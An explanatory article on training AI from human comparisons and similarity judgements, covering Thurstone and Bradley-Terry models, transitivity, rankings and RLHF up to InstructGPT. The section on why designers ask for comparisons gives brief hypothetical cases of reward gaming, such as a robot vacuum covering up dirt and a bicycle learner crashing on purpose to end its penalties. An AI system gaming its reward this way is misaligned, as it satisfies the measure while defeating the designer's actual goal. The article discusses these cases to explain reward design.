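# Learning from human qualitative feedback: preferences and similarity judgements as training data

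## What qualitative feedback is

Qualitative feedback is a human answer in the form of a ranking or choice instead of a number. Engineers use it to train AI systems on qualities that people easily recognise but struggle to measure, such as how good an explanation is or how alike two objects look. Chatbots, robots, image generators and vision models learn from it. In 1927, long before these systems existed, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled comparisons between two things mathematically, on the theory that each answer reflects an inner scale that nobody can observe directly.

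Some of these answers express a preference, as when a chatbot shows its user two replies to the same question and asks which is better. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reproduces one such comparison that ChatGPT showed him. He uses it as an example of noisy data because the two replies are so similar in content.

Other qualitative feedback consists of similarity judgements. *Centaur* (2024), a paper on a computer model of human behaviour, reprints an example in which a person saw a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, and picked the pug as the one that fit least. That choice marks the ladle and the water bottle as the most similar pair, and the person doesn't have to explain it.

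Neither answer contains a quantity, such as how much better the reply was or how unlike a ladle the pug is. A learner has to infer from many such answers how to treat replies and objects that no annotator (a person who supplies feedback) has judged. The answers often contradict one another, and it is hard to decide what the learner should conclude when they do.

### The formats

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback partly by how many items the annotator judges at once. In absolute feedback, the annotator judges one item on its own. A mark from 1 to 10 is a common numeric form, and a thumbs up or down is the crudest qualitative form. In relative feedback, the annotator compares items, so the answer has meaning only in relation to the items shown. In the notation of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025),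 a rating maps one stretch of behaviour to a number in {1, 2, …, 10}, while a comparison maps two stretches to one of three signs: ≻ (the first is better), ≺ (the second is better) or = (neither is better).

| Format | What the annotator does | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two items | One ordered pair |
| Ranking | Puts *k* items in order | *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ordered pairs, so six from four items |
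| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of a short list | Five of the six ordered pairs, if the list has four items; the order of the middle two stays open |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or rejects one item | One label, with no second item to measure it against |
| Triplet comparison | Says which of two items is more similar to a reference item | One inequality between two distances |
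| Odd-one-out choice | Picks the item of three that fits least | Two inequalities between distances |

Designers convert the longer formats into the shorter ones. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), development teams commonly ask people to rank several replies, then split the ranking into pairs for training. Similarity rankings can be converted too. In *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023), an annotator who ranks *m* items by their similarity to a reference supplies *m*(*m* − 1)/2 triplet comparisons. Comparisons derived from rankings take little effort to collect, but they are not independent, since one carelessly placed item can make several of them wrong.

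An odd-one-out choice converts too. *VICE* (2022), which introduces a method for modelling such choices, describes the task as weighing three pairs and choosing the most similar. Write *d*(*A*, *B*) for how far apart two items are in the annotator's mind, and let *A* be the ladle, *B* the water bottle and *C* the pug. Choosing the pug means that *A* and *B* form the closest pair, so

*d*(*A*, *B*) < *d*(*A*, *C*) and *d*(*A*, *B*) < *d*(*B*, *C*).

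The left-hand inequality is a triplet comparison with the ladle as reference, in which the water bottle is closer to the ladle than the pug is. The right-hand one has the water bottle as reference. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, draw the same inference from each choice. The inequalities don't settle the remaining triplet question, whether the pug is more like the ladle or the water bottle.

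The third item matters a good deal in this format. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third item is a table, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, people may pair the milk with the wine instead, because both are drinks. Fixed distances between the items can produce both answers, provided milk lies closer to wine than to tomato.

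Designers also have to decide how to handle an annotator who cannot choose. Lambert notes that Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, offers a "tie" button. Kaufmann and colleagues found that researchers usually treat "equal" as an even chance of either item winning, and often discard a question when the annotator marks the items as incomparable. Some designers allow neither answer, so a forced choice between two replies the annotator finds equally good looks the same in the data as a strong preference.

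### Why designers ask for comparisons, and what they give up

People use rating scales differently. One annotator may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same annotator's 7 may shift over an afternoon as better or worse items appear. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes a rating task in which people score the similarity of two objects from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). The odd-one-out task avoids these inconsistencies because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out, it doesn't require people to interpret a scale in the same way or to have conscious access to a degree of similarity. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) also gives miscalibrated ratings as a reason to look beyond the single rating scale.

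Comparisons also let an expert convey a goal without writing it as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and somebody ordinarily has to define that reward numerically. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) gives examples of how this can go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. A learner penalized for every moment a bicycle leans may do best by crashing immediately, since a crash ends the penalties. For a system that plans cancer treatment, any finite penalty for a patient's death sets how many cures make up for one death. Most doctors would not want to choose that number, but they can often say which of two treatments went better.

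Designers also commonly say that people find comparing easier than rating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* records this as an assumption, and it remains one until someone measures whether people compare or rate more reliably.

Comparisons carry less information than ratings can. A pairwise preference carries at most one bit and an odd-one-out choice at most log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, while a mark from 1 to 10 could carry 3.3. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that, with so little information per label, a model can attribute a choice to some accidental feature of the winning item. The number of possible questions also grows quickly with the number of items. THINGS, the picture collection behind the odd-one-out examples above, covers 1,854 kinds of object, which make more than a billion possible triplets. The 1,450,119 judgements in *Revealing interpretable object representations from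 human behavior* covered roughly 0.13% of them. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) puts the collection at 4.7 million responses, which is still under half a per cent.

Comparisons also don't show how much better one item is than another. If an annotator prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, the answers fit hidden scores of 3, 2 and 1, but they also fit 300, 2 and 1. A learner can recover the gaps only by adding an assumption, usually the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that the better item wins more often when the gap in hidden scores is bigger. Some teams ask annotators how strongly they prefer one item, on scales running from "*A* is much better" to "*B* is much better". Lambert reports that an early Anthropic project used eight such grades and then reduced them to a win or loss for training.

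An answer can win a comparison without being good. Lambert notes that both replies may be wrong, in which case the annotator picks the less wrong one. For robots, Wirth stresses that an annotator who prefers one whole run to another has not said which of the hundreds of movements in it made the difference.

### The learning loop

Nearly all systems of this kind choose a question, collect the answer, fit a model to the answers so far, use the model, and ask again.

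Ou and colleagues ran the loop nearly as fast as it can go, with 360 people steering either a text summariser or a photo editor. For the first four rounds, the system showed outputs from settings spread evenly across the possible range. From the fifth round on, an optimiser fitted a model of what the person seemed to like and proposed new settings, which the person then judged. People could stop once satisfied, up to a limit of twenty rounds.

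In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the loop runs over weeks or months. The system in training, called the policy, produces behaviour, such as robot movements or replies to users, and annotators compare samples. Engineers fit a reward model, a network that predicts the hidden score of a behaviour, and train the policy to score well on it. Annotators then need to compare new samples, because the policy has changed and the old comparisons concern behaviour it no longer produces. Lambert describes a typical contract in which an outside firm delivers preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones.

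For similarity judgements, fitting often means ordinal embedding, in which the learner places the items as points in space so that the distances agree with as many triplet comparisons as possible, as in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019). Here the loop may run only once. For example, the THINGS researchers drew their triplets at random, and their model predicts the answers to triplets nobody has judged.

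The choice of questions affects how often answers conflict. Since human time is expensive, many learners pick the questions they are most uncertain about. One popular measure, the average entropy of the predicted answer, favours pairs for which the model predicts a nearly fifty-fifty split. Kaufmann and colleagues object that these pairs have nearly equal scores, which makes the question hardest and the annotator's answer most random. Selecting them can therefore fill the training data with contradictions. Other selection rules, such as expected information gain, favour questions that a person can answer with some confidence.

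Thumbs feedback can be hard to interpret because the annotator decides when to give it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people press the plus and minus buttons unpredictably and stop pressing them once the system has learned its task. A lack of feedback may therefore mean approval, or only that the person has lost interest.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

People use "inconsistent" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

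The same person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Test-retest consistency measures how often the two answers match. Ou and colleagues note that a person's aim can shift during the optimisation loop, although the optimiser treats it as fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the annotator's state when labelling as a possible cause of systematic shifts in the answers. The standard account allows only for random noise around a stable preference.

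Different people may answer the same question differently. Researchers collected 25 responses to each of a thousand THINGS triplets. The answer is obvious for some triplets (cat, dog, candelabra) but not for others (knife, table, candelabra). From the variation in responses, they calculated that no model could match more than about 67% of individual choices, a limit called the noise ceiling. Guessing would match a third. Because the noise ceiling is calculated from the whole group's responses, it reflects both disagreement between people and any inconsistency within each person, who might have answered differently the next day.

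Answers may also form a cycle, in which a person prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. Nobody has answered the same question twice, so the conflict appears only when all three items are put in one order. A majority can produce a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. Triplet comparisons can cycle as well. For example, a person might say that the water bottle is closer to the ladle than the pug is, that the pug is closer to the water bottle than the ladle is, and that the ladle is closer to the pug than the water bottle is. No set of distances satisfies all three answers.

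Finally, answers may change with the format of the question. An annotator who gives one reply a 7 and another a 6 may choose the second when the two appear side by side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports in its literature review that McCarty and Shrum found in 2000 that forced rankings separated people's preferences more sharply than ratings did, with fewer extreme scores. This difference in spread is evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence than a reversal of preference would be.

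Much of the available data lacks the information needed to distinguish these four. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* lists what an analyst typically sees in an RLHF data set: the prompt, the candidate replies, and a label for the winner. Without a record of who answered or when, an analyst cannot distinguish one annotator who wavers from two who disagree, so a learning method has to assume what a comparison represents.

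Five theories of qualitative feedback are in use. The most common treats each preference as a noisy measurement of a single hidden score. A second treats each similarity judgement as a noisy measurement of a hidden distance. A third holds that preferences can form patterns no score can represent, such as cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the learner should predict each pairwise choice directly. A fourth attributes conflicting answers to differences between people, each of whom may be quite consistent. A fifth holds that people construct their preferences while answering, influenced by the wording, the order and the other items shown. The theories disagree about whether conflicting answers are errors about something fixed, which a learner should average out, or facts about people and their judgements, which it should keep.

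## The view that a preference is a noisy reading of one hidden score

On this view, every item has a value on a single scale, and each judgement adds a random error to that value. Enough judgements recover the value because the errors tend to cancel.

### Thurstone's fluctuating judge

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always pick the same one. He inferred that the excellence a person sees in a specimen fluctuates, and he took its most common level as the specimen's scale value. The spread around that level is wide for an ambiguous specimen and narrow for a clear one. In each comparison, the person picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment.

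Write *S*ᴀ and *S*ʙ for the two scale values, σᴀ and σʙ for the two spreads (as standard deviations), and *r* for the correlation between the fluctuations. With fluctuations that follow the normal bell curve,

P(*A* beats *B*) = Φ( (*S*ᴀ − *S*ʙ) / √(σᴀ² + σʙ² − 2*r*σᴀσʙ) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of one standard deviation gives 84%. The correlation *r* covers influences that act on both specimens at once. It is positive when, for example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both, and negative when a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

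In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all the spreads are equal and the fluctuations are independent. The gap between two items is then √2 times the number of standard deviations that matches the observed win rate, because the difference between two independent fluctuations has √2 times the spread of either one. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling", and an example from another of his articles, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, shows why. Specimen *B* lies one unit above *A*, and *C* lies one and a half units above *B*, but the spread also grows by half at each step. *B* therefore beats *A* 71% of the time, and *C* beats *B* just as often, so anyone who assumed equal spreads would conclude that the two gaps were the same.

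Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as whatever spacing of the items makes one observer's fluctuations normally distributed. He admitted that normality becomes an assumption when the judgements come from a group of people who each judge once, but he thought it safe unless the group "is split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens.

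### The Bradley-Terry formula and its noise

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula that is easier to work with. If *s*ᴀ and *s*ʙ are the hidden scores,

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ)).

An equivalent form gives each item a positive strength *v* = e^*s*, and *A* wins with probability *v*ᴀ / (*v*ᴀ + *v*ʙ). An item four times as strong as the other wins four times as often as it loses.

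The formula follows from Thurstone's model if the errors have a different distribution. Suppose that on each occasion item *A* appears to be worth *s*ᴀ + εᴀ and item *B* appears to be worth *s*ʙ + εʙ, where the two errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and the chance that an error falls below *x* is exp(−e^−*x*).

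Let Δ = *s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ and suppose that *A*'s error happens to be *x*. *A* wins if *B*'s error is below *x* + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^−(*x*+Δ)). To get the overall chance, average this over all values of *x*, weighting each by its Gumbel density, e^−*x* exp(−e^−*x*). Substituting *t* = e^−*x* turns the average into

∫₀^∞ exp(−*t*(1 + e^−Δ)) d*t* = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

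Attaching a Gumbel error to each item avoids a problem with the simpler assumption of a separate logistic error for each pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the error in comparing *A* with *C* has to equal the error for *A* and *B* plus the error for *B* and *C*, and the sum of two independent logistic errors isn't logistic.

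Sun and colleagues also derive the formula for annotators who never change their answers. In this version, each annotator has a fixed bias towards each reply, so the randomness comes entirely from which annotator gets the question. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether individuals waver or differ from one another.

### Fitting the scores

A learner usually chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If item *i* beat item *j* in *w*ᵢⱼ trials, the learner maximises the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ ln P(*i* beats *j*) over all ordered pairs.

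Suppose *A* beats *B* in 8 of 10 trials and *B* beats *C* in 7 of 10, while nobody has compared *A* with *C*. The model can match both results exactly. The score gap is ln(8/2) = 1.39 between *A* and *B* and ln(7/3) = 0.85 between *B* and *C*. These add up to about 2.2, so *A* should beat *C* in about 90% of trials. The strengths of *A*, *B* and *C* are in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3. Thurstone's Case V gives 91% from the same data, and the choice between the two formulas rarely matters much for moderate win rates.

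If *A* had won all ten trials against *B*, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap between their scores grew, so no finite gap would maximize it. Practitioners usually add a penalty on extreme scores to prevent this.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the data can't determine where zero is. Scores of 2.23, 0.85 and 0 predict the same answers as 102.23, 100.85 and 100. Thurstone made the same point about his scale and picked one specimen as the origin. The problem is more serious when some items are never compared, either directly or through a chain of other items. A data set for a chatbot normally compares replies to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, shows that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Such comparisons alone can't establish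 whether a good poem scores higher than a good recipe.

The size of the random error sets the unit of the scale. Doubling both the scores and the error would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a gap of 1.39 measures how far apart two items are relative to the random error in people's judgements.

### Transitivity, and what a result of 60% would mean

The prediction for *A* and *C* exposes the model to a test. Psychologists and economists distinguish two conditions on win rates, both of which start from *A* beating *B* at least half the time and *B* beating *C* at least half the time:

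- Weak stochastic transitivity requires *A* to beat *C* at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires *A* to beat *C* at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates.

The Bradley-Terry model implies both. The score gap from *A* to *C* is the sum of the gaps from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*. Neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either one, and a larger gap means a higher win rate. The same argument works for any formula in which the win rate rises with the difference in scores, including Thurstone's Case V.

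Now suppose people compare *A* with *C*, and *A* wins only 60% of the time. With ten trials per pair, this could easily be luck, since the shortfall from the prediction is about 1.5 standard errors, including the uncertainty in all three results. With a hundred trials per pair and the same percentages, the shortfall would be 4.7 standard errors, and luck would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

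A different noise formula wouldn't explain a 60% win rate for *A* over *C* either. Strong transitivity requires at least 80%. Thurstone's complete equation, with any spreads and correlations, can violate strong transitivity, but it still requires at least 70%. The gap from *A* to *C* is the sum of the other two gaps, and the spread of the difference between *A* and *C* can't exceed the sum of the other two spreads, so *A*'s win rate over *C* can't fall below the smaller of the other two win rates. A reliable 60% would therefore mean that people weren't reading a single scale with normal errors. *A*, *B*, *C* would still be a sensible ranking, because each item beats the ones below it more often than not.

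A Bradley-Terry learner would still produce scores. Fitted to all three results (8, 7 and 6 wins out of 10), the model predicts that *A* beats *B* 67% of the time, *B* beats *C* 57% of the time and *A* beats *C* 73% of the time. The actual rates are 80%, 70% and 60%. Maximum likelihood makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 14 for *A*, 9 for *B* and 7 for *C*, but here the prediction for every pair is off by 13 percentage points. An engineer could not detect these errors from the scores alone.

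Even perfect strong transitivity doesn't guarantee that a score model fits. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) imagine four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre and rank in the same order for comfort. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it is at least 10 kilometres per litre better, and otherwise lean towards comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, so a score model has to make the gap between 1 and 2 larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between 1 and 3 must exceed the gap between 2 and 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in only 7 of 8 comparisons, while car 2 beats car 4 every time because it is more than 10 kilometres per litre better. No set of scores can therefore give the right win rates, whatever the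 noise formula, even though the order of the cars is clear.

Real choices seem to behave in roughly this way. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by the economists Ballinger and Wilcox, whose data "soundly rejected" every noise formula they tried, while strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". That supports the idea of an underlying order more than it supports the exact curve. (Whether real preferences go further and form cycles is a separate question.)

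### More than two options

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a more general form of the model from the assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing *A* and choosing *B* stays the same whatever other options are available. This condition is usually called independence from irrelevant alternatives. It implies that a person chooses an item from any set with probability equal to the item's strength divided by the total strength of the set. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding independent Gumbel errors to the hidden scores also produces the general rule.

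Applying Luce's rule repeatedly gives the Plackett-Luce model of rankings, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. In this model, a person picks the best item from the set, then the best of what remains, and so on. If *A*, *B* and *C* have strengths of 28, 7 and 3, the chance of the ranking *A*, *B*, *C* is 28/38 × 7/10, or about 52%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, present the model as the natural extension of Bradley-Terry for people who rank several replies. The model treats a ranking of *k* replies as *k* − 1 successive choices, whereas a team that splits the ranking into pairs treats every pair as separate evidence.

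The usual test of Luce's condition is a thought experiment. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its paint. Since the blue bus is as attractive as the red one, all three options have equal strength, and Luce's rule gives each a probability of one third. The share of trips by car therefore falls from a half to a third. A more believable result is that the car keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter. The ratio of car to red bus then changes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's condition.

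The problem is the assumption that errors are independent. Anything that makes the commuter feel like taking the bus this morning raises the appeal of both buses. Thurstone's model can represent this with its correlation *r*, but the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models cannot. Differences between people have the same effect. If half the population always drives and the other half always takes a bus, without caring which, every pairwise comparison comes out at 50%. Equal Bradley-Terry scores fit those comparisons perfectly but predict the three-way choice incorrectly. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) also name differences within the population as the main limit on Luce's condition in their textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*.

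The same problem arises with pairs if the blue bus offers a free newspaper. Nearly everyone now prefers the blue bus to the red one, say 99%, but few drivers will switch for a newspaper, so the car still wins about half the time against either bus. Strong transitivity would require the blue bus to beat the car at least 99% of the time. Something similar could happen with two drafts of a chatbot's reply that differ by one corrected typo. Annotators would almost all choose the corrected draft, so a Bradley-Terry model would assign the two drafts very different quality scores.

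### Where the errors should fall

If this view is right, people should contradict themselves mostly over items of nearly equal value. The Bradley-Terry model gives the following numbers if the errors on two occasions are independent.

| Gap in hidden scores | Better item wins | Two answers to the same question differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
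| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Cycles should also occur by chance. If three items have the same score, a quarter of all sets of three answers will form a cycle. With the strengths of 28, 7 and 3, this falls to 11%. The Bradley-Terry formula also requires the two possible cycles (*A* over *B* over *C* over *A*, and the reverse) to be equally common, because the probability of each is the product of the three strengths divided by the same denominator. A lasting surplus in one direction would therefore be evidence against the model, but a large number of cycles among similar items would not.

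The remedy for conflicting answers is therefore to collect more of them, and close pairs need many. For the expected result to be two standard errors from an even split, a pair with a true win rate of 80% needs about 11 answers, while a pair at 55% needs about 400. A learner that only needs to capture large differences in quality can reasonably leave close pairs unsettled.

### Ranking with the wrong formula

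The best defence of the view is that a learner may not need the exact formula, which often fails. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) rank items by their average win rate against an opponent drawn at random from the whole set. If *A* has a higher hidden score than *B*, then *A* is more likely than *B* to beat any given opponent, so *A* also has the higher average. This holds for every noise formula in which the win rate strictly rises with the score gap, so the learner can sort items by counting wins without knowing which formula applies.

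They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can identify the top items from fewer comparisons than this counting rule needs. In their tests, a method built on the Bradley-Terry formula performed poorly on data that didn't follow it. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) shows that, for learners that choose their own questions, knowing the noise formula exactly saves at most a logarithmic factor in the number of comparisons, unless the answers are almost free of noise.

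There is also evidence from practice that a misspecified score can be useful. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) examined eight data sets, seven from games such as chess and tennis and one from the chatbot-comparison site Arena. They split each game data set at random, fitted Bradley-Terry scores on one part, and checked whether those scores improved a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the other part. The scores should add nothing if the Bradley-Terry model is true, but they improved the fit in every game, and a variant of the test rejected the model for Arena too. Part of the misfit may come from players whose skill changes over time.

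Tang and colleagues then compared how well different methods predicted the next result. Elo, the chess rating system, keeps one score per player and adjusts it after each game in proportion to how surprising the result was. Elo and its close relatives predicted better than richer models, which allow cycles, in six of the seven games. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 players and thousands of results for each. On Arena, all the methods' errors were within 0.002 of one another. Tang and colleagues attribute these results to the shortage of data per player, since a model with a separate win rate for every pair has far more to learn. A single score can predict better because it is easier to estimate, so its success is a good reason to use it but only weak evidence that it describes people correctly.

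However, this defence assumes that every pair is sampled with equal probability, as in Shah and Wainwright's learner. If a chatbot instead meets mostly weak opponents, its win count will overstate its strength. Bradley-Terry scores correct for the strength of opponents, but that correction relies on the formula. Tang and colleagues also warn that Elo can rank players inconsistently under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the players have a true order.

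The defence also holds better for the order of the items than for the gaps between their scores. When *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulated errors that weren't logistic, Bradley-Terry estimates were more biased than those from a method that didn't assume a particular error distribution. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found, however, that a method that assumed Bradley-Terry noise still recovered the target distributions fairly well in simulations with other kinds of noise.

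Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put replies in the right order for one common use, in which a system generates many replies and returns the one with the highest score, because any distortion of the scores that preserves their order picks the same reply. In more than 12,000 runs, they compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, which learn from each reply separately whether it won or lost. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when labels were noisier. The labels came from annotators simulated with existing reward models, which made fewer errors when the gap between two replies' scores was larger. Each simulated annotator had a hidden score by construction, so the experiment can compare ways of recovering a score but can't show that people have one.

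A ranking is not enough when a system is trained to maximize its average score. In the worked example, *A* scores 2.23, *B* scores 0.85 and *C* scores 0. A system that produces *A* half the time and *C* half the time averages 1.12, so it beats one that always produces *B*. If *A* scored 1 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the mixture would average 0.5 and *B* would win. Whether training favors the steady system or the erratic one therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which come from the noise formula.

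## Training agents and language models on preference comparisons

A robot or a chatbot acts one step at a time, but an annotator usually judges the finished result. Training a system on comparisons therefore means deciding what people compare, what the learner estimates from their answers, and how to divide credit for a good result among the steps that produced it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the early methods by these choices.

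### What to compare and what to learn

Annotators can compare two actions in the same situation, two situations, or two trajectories (a trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in a run). Comparisons of actions are the easiest to learn from, because the system can take the preferred action. But they are hard to judge, because the annotator has to foresee where each action leads. Turning left might be better immediately or in the long run, and Wirth and colleagues cite experiments in which judgements of immediate benefit proved hard to use. Trajectories are arguably the easiest to judge, since the annotator can see how each one turned out, and they are the most common choice.

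Some methods learn a policy directly from people's preference judgements. One keeps a pool of candidate policies, runs two at a time, has a person judge which run was better, and ranks the candidates by their wins. It can't reuse old judgements for new candidates, so it needs a great many judgements.

Other methods learn the preference relation by training a model to predict, for a given situation and two actions, which action people would choose. The system then chooses the action that wins the most predicted comparisons. These predictions need not form a single order, so they could contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The system would ignore such cycles and only count wins.

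The most popular approach is to learn the hidden score, which economists call utility. The learned utility function can then be used to score new behaviour without further human feedback, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train a policy on those scores. However, any error in the function carries over to the policy.

The problem of assigning credit to individual steps remains. A designer can leave this to the annotators by asking them to judge situations by their long-term prospects. Alternatively, the learner can score each trajectory as a whole, using features that the designer has picked, such as how jerkily a robot arm moves. The approach that became dominant scores each step separately and adds up the scores. It assumes that a step's value depends only on what the system can observe at that step, so it can't account for an annotator marking a robot down because it made the same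 mistake twice.

Wirth and colleagues warn that when two runs start from different positions, one may look better only because it had the better start. They knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons.

### Learning a backflip from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's comparisons of runs to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games. These agents need far more practice than any person could watch, so people were asked to judge less than 1% of it.

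The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward predictor. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward. The system shows a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared. The reward predictor trains on all the answers so far. These processes run at the same time, so the predicted reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

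The predictor assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's hidden score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the sums for two clips are 2 and 0.5, the model gives the first clip an 82% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.20 if the person picks that clip and 1.70 if they pick the other. An "equal" answer moves the two sums closer together.

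The predictor has to learn from many comparisons which steps made a clip better. If people consistently prefer clips of an upright robot, whatever else happens in them, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to assign reward to the upright steps.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. In the plain formula, the probability of such an error shrinks toward zero as the gap in predicted reward grows. With a gap of 10, an answer that contradicts the prediction would produce a loss of 10, and training would distort the predicted rewards to fit that answer. The allowance for random answers gives the wrong choice at least a 5% chance, which reduces the loss to 3. Training then treats the answer as a probable slip instead of strong evidence that the gap is wrong.

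The system chooses its questions by training several predictors (usually three), each on a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and asks about the ones on which the predictors disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
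|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but no progress past the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moved forward on one leg |
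| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the race, but changes of scenery confused it |

Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The backflip is the best-known result, but the robot tasks are better evidence because the researchers could measure success with a known reward function. For the backflip, they gave the feedback themselves and judged the outcome on video. Even on the robot tasks, each result with human feedback comes from a single training run.

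The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. On all but two tasks, human answers were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. On a task with a four-legged robot, people did better than the program because their instructions told them to prefer an upright robot. The other exception was Enduro, where a learner rarely passes another car by accident. People tended to favour any progress towards passing one, and the system beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's real score. So people seem to have judged how promising a clip looked as well as the points scored in it.

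A further test shows why people need to keep comparing clips during training. When they made all their comparisons at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. This happened because the predictor had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

Christiano and colleagues believed, as many do, that people compare more consistently than they score, but they tested comparisons against scores using answers from a program instead of people. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot, and neither format was consistently better on Atari. The robot results show that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when every answer is correct.

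### From clips to chatbot replies

OpenAI extended the method to following general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages that became the usual RLHF pipeline.

1. About 40 contractors wrote model replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
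2. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model then generated replies to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores.

A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because every reply turned up in as many as eight separate training updates. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same update solved the problem. For a prompt *x* with *k* replies, the loss is the average over the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of

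−ln σ( *r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser) ),

where *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. The formula doesn't fix the zero point, so the team shifted the scores until the contractors' own replies averaged zero.

In the third stage, the language model doesn't receive the raw score. It receives

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ),

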